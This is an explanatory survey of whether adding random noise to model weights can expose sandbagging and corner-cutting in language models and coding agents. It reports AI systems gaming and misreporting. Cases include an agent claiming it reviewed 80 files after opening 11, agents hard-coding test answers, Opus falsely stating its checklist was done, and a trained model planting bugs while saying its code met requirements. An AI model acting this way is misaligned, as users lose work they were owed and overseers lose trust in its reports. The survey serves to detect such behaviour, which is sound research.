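# Noise injection into model weights as a test for deliberate corner-cutting

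## What the test is meant to decide

Weight-noise testing is meant to show whether a language model can do better than its scores suggest. An evaluator adds small random numbers to the model's parameters, runs the altered model on the same tasks and compares the results. The noise normally lowers the score, but when a model is holding back a skill, the noise sometimes disrupts whatever is suppressing the skill before it damages the skill itself, and the score rises. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported such rises in models that the experimenters had prompted or trained to underperform.

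A related problem arises with coding agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, edit code and run programs over many steps. Users have caught these agents reporting skipped work as done, or writing code that does little beyond passing the tests the agent can see. Adding noise to an agent's weights might show whether it is suppressing better work or just behaving as training shaped it to. Nobody appears to have published results from using the test on corner-cutting that arose on its own, so its use on coding agents remains a proposal.

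### Weights, noise and training

A language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights, or parameters, are the stored numbers that the layers multiply by, and a large model has billions of them. A skill such as writing a parser depends on a great many weights at once rather than on any single one.

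To add Gaussian noise, the evaluator draws a random number for every weight from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to that weight. If θ stands for the full list of weights, the altered model runs on

θ′ = θ + ε, where each entry of ε comes independently from N(0, σ²).

The standard deviation σ is the noise level. About two thirds of the draws fall within σ of zero, so at σ = 0.001 a weight of 0.030 will usually land between 0.029 and 0.031. A seed is one draw of all the numbers, and two seeds at the same noise level give differently damaged models. At σ = 0 nothing changes, and at a high enough σ the model produces gibberish. The procedure needs no retraining, but it needs access to the weights, which the customers of a commercial coding agent do not have.

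Developers train a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A LoRA adapter is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It leaves an existing weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) needs only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original matrix, so adapters are a convenient way to install a behaviour in a model for an experiment.

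In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the grader can be an automated test suite. If a task has a loophole, training can settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward, which researchers call reward hacking. The US standards agency NIST explained this problem in a 2025 note on cheating in evaluations.

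### Sandbagging, laziness and test special-casing

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The developer may cause it, for instance to make a model look less capable than it is, or the model may do it on its own. In both cases, the model has the skill being tested.

Corner-cutting means delivering less than the task required while presenting the work as complete. This definition deliberately leaves out the agent's purpose. NIST similarly counts a solution to an evaluation as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended or understood. An inspector can therefore establish that an agent cut corners by comparing the work with the instructions. Whether the agent did so deliberately is a separate question that is harder to answer.

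One form of corner-cutting is laziness, which means stopping early or skipping parts of a task that the model could have done. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, a July article for *Fortune*, describes a case she heard about from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the issues and fix what it could. The agent supplied a full report and said it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand story about a single user, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. It is still a clear example of the problem, because the agent was able to open files but stopped after 11 and reported the other 69 as done.

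An agent can be lazy because of the software or instructions around its model, and adding noise to the weights is the wrong way to find such a fault. Nolan also describes an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published in April 2026. Laurenzo concluded that the tool had become lazy, breaking off its reasoning early and taking the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic attributed this to a range of programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

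Test special-casing is a different kind of shortfall, in which the agent writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, lists two common forms, which are fixed values that match the answers the tests expect and chains of "if" statements keyed to the exact inputs the tests use. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which calls the behaviour visible-test overfitting, gives a subtler example from Carbon, a date library for PHP, in which an agent shaped a branch of the program's logic around a configuration it had seen in a visible test.

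The usual check is a set of held-out tests, which the agent never sees. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 substantial programs, each from a written specification and a visible test suite, and then ran held-out tests that combined the same features. For one task, a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line hash table. Its own compiler looked up each input in the table and emitted code to print the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

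Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The run used AIDE, a search program that generates many candidate solutions and develops the best, and AIDE selected the hash table because its visible score was higher. So the model could do better honest work than it delivered. But the search program made part of the choice, and adding noise to the model's weights would not change that program.

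Cases this blatant are rare. In the failure Zhao and colleagues saw most often, the agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. One SQL database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. They do not regard this failure as deliberate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes another class that is hard to judge, "heuristic solutions", such as code that handles small inputs properly but returns a fixed guess for large ones. On 145 well-posed problems, Claude Code with a 2025 model hard-coded test answers in 2.1% of its solutions and used heuristics in 20.7%. Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of its solutions, and Google's Gemini CLI in none.

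The three agents hard-coded between 22% and 44% of the time on nine further problems, whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. An honest program had almost no chance of passing some of these tests, so an agent that hard-coded there may have had no better solution to suppress. Nine problems are also too few to make these percentages very reliable.

### Greenblatt's account and the dispute over it

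Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described lazy agents in much more detail in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He drew mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models that now have successors. He writes that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left part of the job undone and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip harder parts that a program could not easily check. In its closing report, it listed at length what it had done, but left out the gaps or mentioned them where a reader might miss them.

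In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked the agent to convert a codebase to asynchronous operation so that the program could be interrupted at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones. It implemented none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised had not changed. The agent's summary presented this as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the codebase, it said it had not.

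Instructions to be thorough did not stop the corner-cutting. Greenblatt added a checklist for the agent to complete before stopping, and then a "stop hook", a script that let the agent exit only after it had printed a statement that the checklist was complete. The agent sometimes printed the statement when it was false. Greenblatt finally used separate reviewers and smaller tasks, which mostly contained the problem but made the work slower and more bloated.

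He calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that its main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where silently skipping a difficult part may have earned a better mark than failing visibly. He does not think it reflects coherent hostile goals or intentional sabotage. He bases this on his own experience of giving agents unusually hard tasks and long autonomous runs, and he says that he is guessing at causes and that some of his examples may be failures of ability. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. One commenter reported within days that Opus 4.7, released just after the post, was already better at finishing its work.

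The main disagreement in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* was about how to interpret the facts. An employee of an AI lab accepted them and conceded that the behaviour was more common than he had thought, but he attributed it to "learned heuristics". On this view, the models follow simple habits that worked well in training. They misrepresent their work out of habit rather than strategy, and will generally admit a mistake when asked. The employee considered such misalignment less frightening than scheming, and easier to detect and measure. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, though he suspected that some of what Opus did to make its mistakes less visible was "partially intentional". Another commenter thought Greenblatt had been too mild, because everything he described would fit models that were trying, to the best of their ability, to do what training would have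 rewarded.

A model's ready admission that it left a task unfinished is ambiguous evidence of deliberate corner-cutting. Recognising unfinished work when asked about it is much easier than finishing it, so a model could reliably recognise that a task was incomplete without being able to complete it. Greenblatt takes the admissions as a sign that the model may have known "at some level" that it was not finishing the task.

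### Two hypotheses

Applied to corner-cutting, the noise test sets two explanations against each other.

The suppression hypothesis holds that the model can do the work properly, but a separable part of its computation blocks that skill. In the case of the 80 files, the processing that leads the agent to open the twelfth file would be intact, and something else in the network would override it. The learned-policy hypothesis holds that the network as a whole produces the behaviour of stopping at 11 and reporting 80, because training rewarded behaviour like it. The agent may still have every component skill it needs, and different training might combine those skills into finished work, but nothing in the network is blocking an existing process that would finish the job.

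If the agent has a suppression mechanism, some moderate noise level should raise the honest-solution rate (the share of tasks where the agent's solution passes held-out tests and special-cases nothing) above its noise-free level. If corner-cutting is the policy the agent learned, noise should only degrade its work, and the honest-solution rate should stay level or fall as σ grows.

The suppression prediction depends on the mechanism being more fragile than the skill it blocks. If the two are equally robust, noise will damage both at the same time and the rate will never rise. The two hypotheses also don't correspond exactly to the positions in the dispute over Greenblatt's post. "Learned heuristics" sound like a learned policy, but a model could also use its ordinary computation to deceive strategically, and a suppression mechanism could be a crude reflex that involves no strategy. The noise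 test provides evidence about how the behaviour is built into the network, and only indirectly about whether it is deliberate.

The answer would still change what a developer should do. If the model is suppressing a skill, the developer should try to draw it out (elicitation) through better prompts, fine-tuning or other means. Suppression also raises a question of trust, because earlier evaluations will have understated what the model can do, and a mechanism that withholds good work in one setting may do the same in settings that nobody has examined.

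If the model has learned a bad policy, the developer needs to revisit the training signal. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favour longer answers because they looked more thorough, so models learned to write them. Long answers are expensive, so developers began to reward brevity, and when they push that too far, models do less than the user asked without saying so. On this account, the remedy is a grader that detects skipped work.

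Such graders are hard to build. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a richer set of visible tests, including some that exercised several features together. The gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. They changed the feedback during a task and did not retrain any model. Still, developers who design training rewards will probably also find that a better test helps an agent much less if it lacks the ability to do the task.

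## Running the test on a model known to underperform

To find out whether the noise test works, researchers take a model whose ability they have already measured, make it score badly, and check whether noise brings the score back. Cameron Tice and nine colleagues did this with models of several sizes and designs in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

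### The procedure

Tice and colleagues first run the model on a set of questions with its weights unchanged to get a baseline accuracy, b. They then add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0001 to the weights, run the same questions again and record the new accuracy. They repeat this, raising σ by 0.0001 each time until it reaches 0.01, for a total of 100 noise levels. With five seeds at each level, a full sweep takes 500 noisy runs for one model on one set of questions.

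The noise levels cover a wide range. At the highest level, a weight of 0.030 usually ends up between 0.020 and 0.040. The evaluator cannot know in advance which noise levels might raise performance, so small steps between levels reduce the risk of missing them.

The result of the sweep is the improvement ratio,

φ = m / b,

where m is the best accuracy the model reaches at any noise level. If a model scores 40% without noise and 60% at its best noise level, φ is 1.5. A sweep that includes σ = 0 can't give a ratio below 1, because m is then at least as large as b. And because m is the best of many results, a lucky run can push the ratio a little above 1 even if noise does the model no good.

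### Three ways to make a model underperform

In the simplest setting, the experimenters told the model in its prompt to do badly. In the second, they used password-locked models, which a developer has fine-tuned to hide a skill, and so score poorly, unless the prompt contains a particular password. An evaluator who knows the password can measure the hidden skill directly.

In both settings, noise raised the scores of underperforming models much more than those of models in their standard condition, but the two groups nearly overlapped. The highest ratio for a standard model was 1.143, and the lowest for an underperforming model was 1.178. A cut-off of 1.16 would have sorted all these cases correctly, but only someone who had seen the results could have chosen it.

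A gap of that size is also hard to measure. If two models both score 40% without noise, a ratio of 1.143 would raise the first to 45.7%, and a ratio of 1.178 would raise the second to 47.1%. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of either score on a test of 1,000 questions, which is about 1.6 points. An evaluator would learn very little from a ratio near 1.15 in an unfamiliar model, but a ratio of 2 would be hard to dismiss.

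Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell sandbagging models from others by their response to noise, and it was right 96.2% of the time. A linear version, which applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of the inputs, was right 86.7% of the time, so some of the useful information lay in patterns that a weighted sum misses. An accuracy of 96.2% is less reassuring when sandbagging is rare. If one model in 100 sandbags, and the classifier has the same error rate for sandbagging models as for others, about four out of five models it flags will not be sandbagging.

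The third setting comes closest to a model that underperforms of its own accord. The experimenters gave Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, a note offering an incentive for low scores, but nobody told it to do badly. It scored 66.6% without noise in its weights and 100% with noise, a ratio of 1.5.

This is the most interesting of the three results, but it has the least data behind it. The test had only 30 problems, so the whole gain is about ten problems. If the model's true success rate without noise was two thirds, the chance of a perfect score in any one run would be about five in a million. But 20 correct answers out of 30 are also compatible with a true rate of 80%. At that rate, the chance is about one in 800, and a search through 500 independent runs would find a perfect score nearly half the time. Luck probably doesn't explain the result, but a few hundred more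 problems would have settled the question.

### When noise raises a score

A small model of the model makes the logic of the test clearer. Let c(σ) be the chance that the language model has the skill to solve a task at noise level σ, and let s(σ) be the chance that the suppression is active on that task. If the language model succeeds only when it has the skill and the suppression is off, and the two are independent, then

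honest score = c(σ) × (1 − s(σ)).

Suppose a model could solve 80% of the tasks but suppresses the skill on three quarters of them, and a moderate amount of noise cuts its skill to 60%.

| Case | Skill, c | Suppression, s | Honest score, c(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Noise that also weakens the suppression | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Noise that leaves the suppression as it was | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

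In the second row, the model has lost a quarter of its skill, but its score has nearly doubled. The noise multiplied the skill by 0.75 and the share of tasks free of suppression by 2.4, from 0.25 to 0.60, so the score rose by a factor of 1.8. In the third row, s stays fixed, so the score can only fall as the skill falls. A learned policy would behave the same way.

The general condition follows from the formula. The score rises with a little more noise when

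−c′/c < −s′/(1 − s),

where c′ and s′ are the rates at which skill and suppression change as σ grows. In words, the skill must shrink by a smaller proportion than the unsuppressed share of tasks grows. In the example, with c down to 0.60, the suppression has to fall below about 0.67 before the score gains anything. A mechanism that weakens from 0.75 to 0.70 is breaking down, and yet the score drops to 0.18. An evaluator who looked only at the score would miss it.

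The formula also puts a ceiling on the ratio. If noise never improves the skill, the best it can do is remove the suppression completely and leave the skill intact, which gives φ = 1/(1 − s₀), where s₀ is the suppression without noise. For s₀ = 0.75 the ceiling is 4. For a model that holds back on only one task in ten it is 1.11, which is lower than the ratio of 1.143 that one standard model reached. By the same arithmetic, a model has to hold back on more than an eighth of its tasks before even a perfect result could stand out from the standard models. The test therefore suits heavy underperformance much better than occasional lapses. (The standard model's 1.143 also shows that measured scores don't always obey the assumption that noise only lowers c.)

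The formula needs one more term for multiple-choice questions, because a model that is suppressing its ability still picks an answer and is sometimes right. If g is its accuracy when suppressing, the score becomes c(1 − s) + gs. This matters most for a model trained to choose wrong answers. Such a model might score 5% on four-option questions, and noise that reduced it to random guessing would raise its score to 25%. The ratio would be 5, although none of the hidden skill had come back. A high ratio therefore means little unless the noisy score is clearly above the level of guessing. Mistral Large's perfect score is well above that level.

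### A replication in which only some seeds worked

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a final project write-up from the AI safety training programme ARENA, reproduces the main effect on a different model and different questions. The author used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and the first 350 problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The normal prompt told the model it was a talented mathematician, while the sandbagging prompt told it to underperform and be much less capable than normal. Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final line in a fixed format.

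The author added noise to every parameter, with ten seeds and five noise levels, and ran both prompts on each altered model. Under the sandbagging prompt, accuracy recovered for only some seeds. An evaluator who had tried just one seed might have seen no recovery and cleared the model.

Within a single seed, the five noise levels used the same random numbers at different scales. With some seeds, a small amount of noise made the sandbagging model perform worse and a larger amount made it perform better, so an evaluator who stopped at the first decline would stop too soon. However, the author was not completely sure that the code scaled the noise this way and recommended further checks.

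In the transcripts, when the model underperformed, it most often answered at once without reasoning, even though the sandbagging prompt still asked it to reason step by step. Across the noisy runs, accuracy under the sandbagging prompt was closely related to how often the model skipped its reasoning. Under the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped its reasoning at any noise level.

This plausibly explains why the seeds differed so much, with some helping and others not. Whether the model reasons or guesses depends largely on the first word or two it writes. If it starts a calculation, it finishes it as it normally would. Noise only has to change that first choice, and because the noise is random, it can make either reasoning or guessing more likely. In the formula, s depends on this one easily changed decision, while c depends on skills spread across the whole network.

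The author also noticed subtler tactics. In one problem, a sea monster eats a ship once every hundred years, and the model calculated as if it ate one every year. In another, the model seemed to exploit an ambiguity about the price of cheese, though the author calls this reading speculative. A model with 1.5 billion parameters often makes such mistakes unintentionally, so a single transcript can't show that it made one on purpose.

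A larger group has also repeated the result with prompted models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds the noise through randomly initialised LoRA adapters scaled by σ. The ratio was typically about 2 for models instructed to sandbag, but much smaller for models trained to underperform. Low-rank noise is far less varied than noise drawn independently for each weight, so the effect on prompted models doesn't seem to depend on the exact form of the noise.

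### What the noise has to break

At least one model does something cruder than "suppression", a word that suggests the model works out the right answer and then steers away from it. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, 2,000 questions with ten options each. When told to sandbag, the model chose option E for about half of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%.

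Cacioli then rotated the options so that each letter had different content. The model still chose E about half the time. It scored 72.1% when the right answer was at E, far above its honest average, and 4.3% when the right answer was at A. Cacioli concludes that the model was mostly following a preference for certain positions, not avoiding answers it knew. His stricter test, which checked for each question whether the model chose the same letter after the rotation, was inconclusive.

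The figure of 72.1% also suggests that the model's knowledge still had some effect. If it had ignored the content entirely, it would have been right about half the time when the answer was at E, because it chose E about half the time overall. The preference for E seems to have partly overridden that knowledge. Noise that weakened the preference would then let more of the knowledge affect the answers, but Cacioli did not add any noise, and only this one model followed the instruction properly. The other two he tried lost 1.3 and 2.5 points, so there was almost nothing for noise to recover.

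In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) provide more direct evidence for a separable mechanism. They made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform on multiple-choice science questions by prompting, by fine-tuning with a password lock, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation. They then looked inside the models for the point where the underperformance began.

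A language model of this kind passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Tan and colleagues recorded the stream at each layer while the model was answering honestly and again while it was underperforming, and took the average difference between the two. That difference defines a single direction among the thousands in the stream. They then let the model underperform, but at one layer they reset the stream's position along that direction to the honest value and changed nothing else.

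In 28 of 33 cases, this one edit restored most of the lost accuracy, and the median recovery was 96%. It worked only at certain layers. The proposed explanation is that early layers encode the intention to underperform along the axis, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. An edit made too early fails because later layers restore the intention, and one made too late fails because the answer is already determined. In one password-locked version of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the edit worked at any layer from 11 to 19.

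The noise test depends on a separable mechanism of this kind, and Tan and colleagues show that such mechanisms exist, at least in models that experimenters have made to underperform. The test also requires the mechanism to be more fragile than the skill, which their results don't show because they did not add noise to the weights. Their edit was also far more precise than random noise, since it targeted one axis using recordings of the honest model.

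They also used a technique called circuit breaking to make a password-locked model resist the edit. They retrained it so that, whenever the password was missing, a whole range of layers changed the model's internal state. The model still had the skill, since the password restored it, but editing a single layer failed in all 15 attempts, with a median recovery of 2%. Suppression can evidently be spread as widely through a network as a skill is, in which case there may be no weak point for random noise to disrupt.

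### Did the model just overlook the instruction?

A rise in score has a simpler explanation when the experimenter has told the model to do badly. The sandbagging prompt differs from the normal one by a sentence or two. If noise makes the model slightly worse at reading prompts, so that it overlooks those sentences, it will answer as it would have without them and its score will rise. The rise would then not be evidence about models that underperform when no prompt tells them to.

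Several findings support this reading for prompted models. Two of the three models in Cacioli's study largely disregarded the instruction even without noise, so small models seem to follow such instructions unreliably. In the Qwen replication, small changes of wording likewise determined whether the model sandbagged at all.

The replication also provides a partial check on whether noise makes a model overlook instructions in general. If it did, the model should also have overlooked the other instructions in its prompt, but in most of the high-accuracy runs it reasoned step by step, as both prompts asked. This check isn't decisive, because a model trained heavily on arithmetic will tend to reason step by step anyway. Noise may have made the model fall back on its habits, and the instruction to underperform was the only one that conflicted with them.

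A better experiment would add a harmless but unusual instruction, such as ending every answer with a particular word, to the prompt that tells the model to underperform. If the model stopped following both instructions at the same noise level, the natural explanation would be that the noise made it overlook them. If its score recovered while it kept adding the word, the noise would have disrupted something more specific to the underperformance.

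When noise raises a password-locked model's accuracy, the cause can't be that the model overlooked an instruction to do badly, because its prompt contains no such instruction. The absence of the password triggers the poor performance, so the noise must be acting on something that fine-tuning put into the weights. These locks may be easy to disturb. When Tan and colleagues inserted the stored internal traces of a wrong password into a locked model, some wrong passwords restored its accuracy as fully as the right one. Noise might unlock a model by producing an internal state similar enough to a password's, but that would still count as breaking a suppression mechanism.

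Mistral Large falls between the two cases because it had the note but no instruction to underperform. To act on the note, the model had to read it, recognize that a low score would be to its advantage, and then underperform on purpose. Noise could have interrupted any of these steps, and if it interrupted the first, the model merely overlooked a piece of text. The model's written reasoning could help show which step failed. If the model mentions the note there and then solves the problems properly, that would suggest a later step failed. Reasoning that never mentions the note would be just as consistent with the model having overlooked it.

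The password-locked results are therefore more relevant than the prompted ones to a coding agent that nobody told to cut corners, even though prompted models give some of the most striking rises. An agent's prompt can still contain text that encourages corner-cutting, such as a system instruction to be brief, and noise might raise the agent's honest-solution rate only by weakening that text's effect. An evaluator can easily rule this out by deleting the text and rerunning the agent without noise.

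Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test coding, and they describe their explanation of the rise only as likely. Unlike someone evaluating a lazy agent, they and the later experimenters could directly measure how well the model would have done by removing the instruction or supplying the password.

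## What remains of the signal when underperformance is trained in

Two experiments on models trained to underperform come closest to the case of a coding agent that nobody told to cut corners. One tested large models whose makers had tried to hide the underperformance, and noise barely separated sandbagging from honest work. The other tested a coding model that writes faulty programs when cued. Noise raised its score for a while, but the experimenters put the noise in a place that an auditor of an ordinary agent could not identify.

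### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging when somebody was working to conceal it. A red team prepared five models and a set of benchmark tasks, and a blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. Three of the models were honest. The other two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model that the red team had trained to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar held back on most of the tasks, and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a hacking exercise in which the model uses command-line tools to find a hidden string.

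The blue team at first classified only one model correctly, and said it was confident that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. When it was allowed to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly. Cedar's wrong answers read like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, so a test that doesn't rely on transcripts, such as weight noise, is attractive.

The blue team never tried noise. The researchers tried it after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so a good result would have shown only that noise might have helped. For each model and task, they added random LoRA adapters at rising noise levels, with several seeds, and calculated the improvement ratio. They list Cedar and Oak, with and without their passwords, as the models tested. They don't list the three honest models, which would have been the fairest check for false alarms.

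### A small average difference

The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. If sandbagging made no difference to the ratio, a gap this large would arise by chance about 18 times in 1,000 (p = 0.018). Prompted models typically reached a ratio of about 2 with the same kind of noise, so the form of the noise can't explain why Cedar and Oak responded so weakly.

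The p-value of 0.018 calls for some caution because the researchers probably counted several seeds on the same task as separate measurements. The ratios had standard deviations of about 0.116 and 0.076, and with that much spread, an ordinary significance test needs about 35 measurements in each group to reach that p-value. Two models and a handful of tasks can't supply that many separate cases. Seeds on the same task share a model, a set of questions and a starting score, so together they carry less information than 35 independent cases would.

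Even if the average difference is real, it would be little help in judging a single suspect model. The honest models in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* had ratios from 1.000 to 1.143, and 1.094 is well inside that range. A cut-off of 1.16 would have sorted that paper's models perfectly, but if the ratios in the auditing game roughly followed bell curves, it would miss about 70% of the sandbagging cases there and wrongly flag about 5% of the others.

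### How much there was to recover

The ratio can be low even when noise breaks the suppression. If noise did nothing except remove the suppression, the highest possible ratio would be the score with the password divided by the score without it, which is not much above 1 for some tasks in the auditing game.

| Model and task | Score without password | Score with password | Ratio if fully unlocked |
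|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 37% | 45% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, BigCodeBench (programming) | 44% | 48% | 1.09 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 31% | 58% | 1.87 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 1.63 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28% | 41% | 1.46 |

Cedar's ratio reached about 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, so on those two tasks the best noisy run scored at least as high as the model did with the password. On BIG-Bench Hard it seems to have scored higher, because 1.25 times the starting score of 75% is about 94%. Part of that is probably luck, since the ratio is based on the best of many runs.

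The small gaps explain only part of the weak average. Cedar's four-point gap on BigCodeBench is below the researchers' five-point threshold for sandbagging. On the other five rows, full recovery would give an average ratio of about 1.48. The average gain was 0.094, about a fifth of the possible 0.48, so on most of these tasks noise failed to recover most of the hidden ability.

The table also shows why the auditing game can't settle much about code. BigCodeBench was its only programming benchmark apart from the hacking exercise. Even a perfect recovery there would have produced a ratio of only about 1.09, below the 1.143 that Tice and colleagues measured in one honest model.

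### Rises in models with nothing to hide

Noise often raised the scores of Cedar and Oak even after the researchers had supplied the password, though usually by slightly less than without it. The password had already unlocked the models, so an evaluator would be wrong to take such a rise as evidence of sandbagging.

Noise also raised Oak's scores on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, where the red team had not intended it to underperform. Without noise, Oak scored 80% on BIG-Bench Hard and the model it was trained from scored 88%, so the training had accidentally done some damage that noise might have undone. On GPQA Diamond, noise raised Oak's score even though the training had not lowered it (Oak scored 49% and the original model 48%).

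Oak's tic-tac-toe score rose strongly under noise. The researchers count this as a success in their appendix, where they describe Oak as sandbagging at the game, but their main text says that Oak sandbagged only on Intercode CTF. They also left Oak's tic-tac-toe scores out of the contest because many runs timed out and the results depended on the computer that ran them. If the main text is right, the rise is either another false alarm or a product of unstable scores.

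To find out what the ratio was measuring, the researchers compared it with the model's shortfall, meaning how far its noise-free score fell below the original Meta model's on the same task. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.74), so the shortfall accounts for a little over half of the variation in the ratio. The relationship was about equally steep for locked and unlocked models, so deliberate and accidental shortfalls of the same size produced similar rises. The researchers conclude that noise can reveal that a model is underperforming but not why. The test responds in much the same way to sandbagging and to underelicitation, an innocent gap between what a model can do and what a given prompt gets out of it.

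The researchers were surprised that the method worked at all on Intercode CTF and tic-tac-toe, where a model acts over many steps and noise can disrupt any of them. The signal was less clear than on simple questions, but they could still detect it. This is mildly encouraging for coding agents, which work over many more steps.

### A coding model that fails on cue

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested weight noise directly on coding tasks. Their main subject is a model that deliberately avoids good solutions during reinforcement learning so that training cannot reward them. They trained Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, to fail BigCodeBench tasks whenever the task's code imported a software library that safety evaluators often use. BigCodeBench gives a model the description of a Python function and runs tests on the function the model writes.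 Qwen3-14B passed about 65% of the tests without the import and about 20% with it.

In one example, the task was to fit exponential curves to several datasets. In its private reasoning, the model first noted the import and stated that it would underperform. It then wrote a function that ran but used the wrong formula and swapped the two inputs, and told the user that the code met the requirements.

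Planting a bug in code resembles corner-cutting more than giving a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question does, because the model hands over a plausible program and describes it falsely. It still differs from laziness, because it takes about as much work as writing the function correctly and the model has to know what correct code would look like. An agent that stops after opening 11 of 80 files does less work, and it may never have worked out what the other 69 needed.

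Jang and colleagues raised the noise level from 0 to 0.03 in steps of 0.001, using three seeds, and ran each altered model with and without the trigger. Without the trigger, the score fell steadily as the noise grew, but with it, the score rose until the noise level reached roughly 0.02. Both scores then collapsed towards zero. The suppression hypothesis predicts this pattern.

Jang and colleagues plot the rise but do not state its size in the text. Full recovery would take the score from about 20% to 65%, a ratio of 3.25, and they describe the lock as only partly disrupted. Three seeds are also few, given that only some of the ten seeds helped in the earlier replication with a small Qwen model. The main curves show the best of the three seeds at each noise level, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. However, the runs without the trigger were also plotted by best seed,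 and those scores still fell, so the selection alone probably doesn't account for the difference.

### Noise aimed at the lock

Jang and colleagues added noise only to the model's LoRA adapter and left the original 14 billion weights alone. An adapter, as explained earlier, changes a weight matrix W to W + BA. Adding random matrices E_B and E_A to the two halves of the adapter gives, apart from a constant scaling factor,

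W + (B + E_B)(A + E_A) = W + BA + E_B A + B E_A + E_B E_A.

The original matrix W appears unchanged on the right-hand side. Qwen3-14B could pass about 65% of the tests before it was trained to fail, so most of its coding skill is in W, while the habit of failing on cue is in BA. Two of the three noise terms also contain one of the trained matrices, A or B. The term E_B A responds to the same input features as the trained adapter but turns them into random output. The term B E_A responds to random features but sends them to the same output directions as the trained adapter. Much of the noise therefore affects the input features and output directions that the lock uses.

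The noise also did some damage to the skill, as the falling score without the trigger shows, because all three terms disturb the layer's output. But the suppression was much more likely to break before the skill in this experiment than it would have been with noise spread over the whole model.

An auditor of an ordinary coding agent has no such target, because developers don't train laziness into an adapter separate from the weights that hold the agent's skills. If they did, the auditor could restore the better behaviour by removing the adapter, without any noise. A developer who had kept a copy of the weights from before a suspect round of training could add noise in proportion to how far each weight had moved since. That would come closer to the experiment, but it would also affect every useful skill the agent learned in that round.

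Noise levels for adapters also can't be compared directly with those for full weights. Each entry of E_B E_A is a sum of r products, where r is the adapter's rank, and its standard deviation is √r × σ². At σ = 0.02 and a rank of 16, that is 0.0016. A noise level of 0.02 in an adapter is therefore not twice as strong as the 0.01 maximum that Tice and colleagues applied to full weights.

### A second model with no rise

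Jang and colleagues ran the same test on another version of Qwen3-14B, which answered multiple-choice biology questions using a search tool. They had trained it to make useless searches whenever a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation. Under noise, its score with the tag never rose above its score without it. The two scores stayed close at low noise levels, but the score with the tag collapsed at a noise level of about 0.025, compared with about 0.035 for the score without it.

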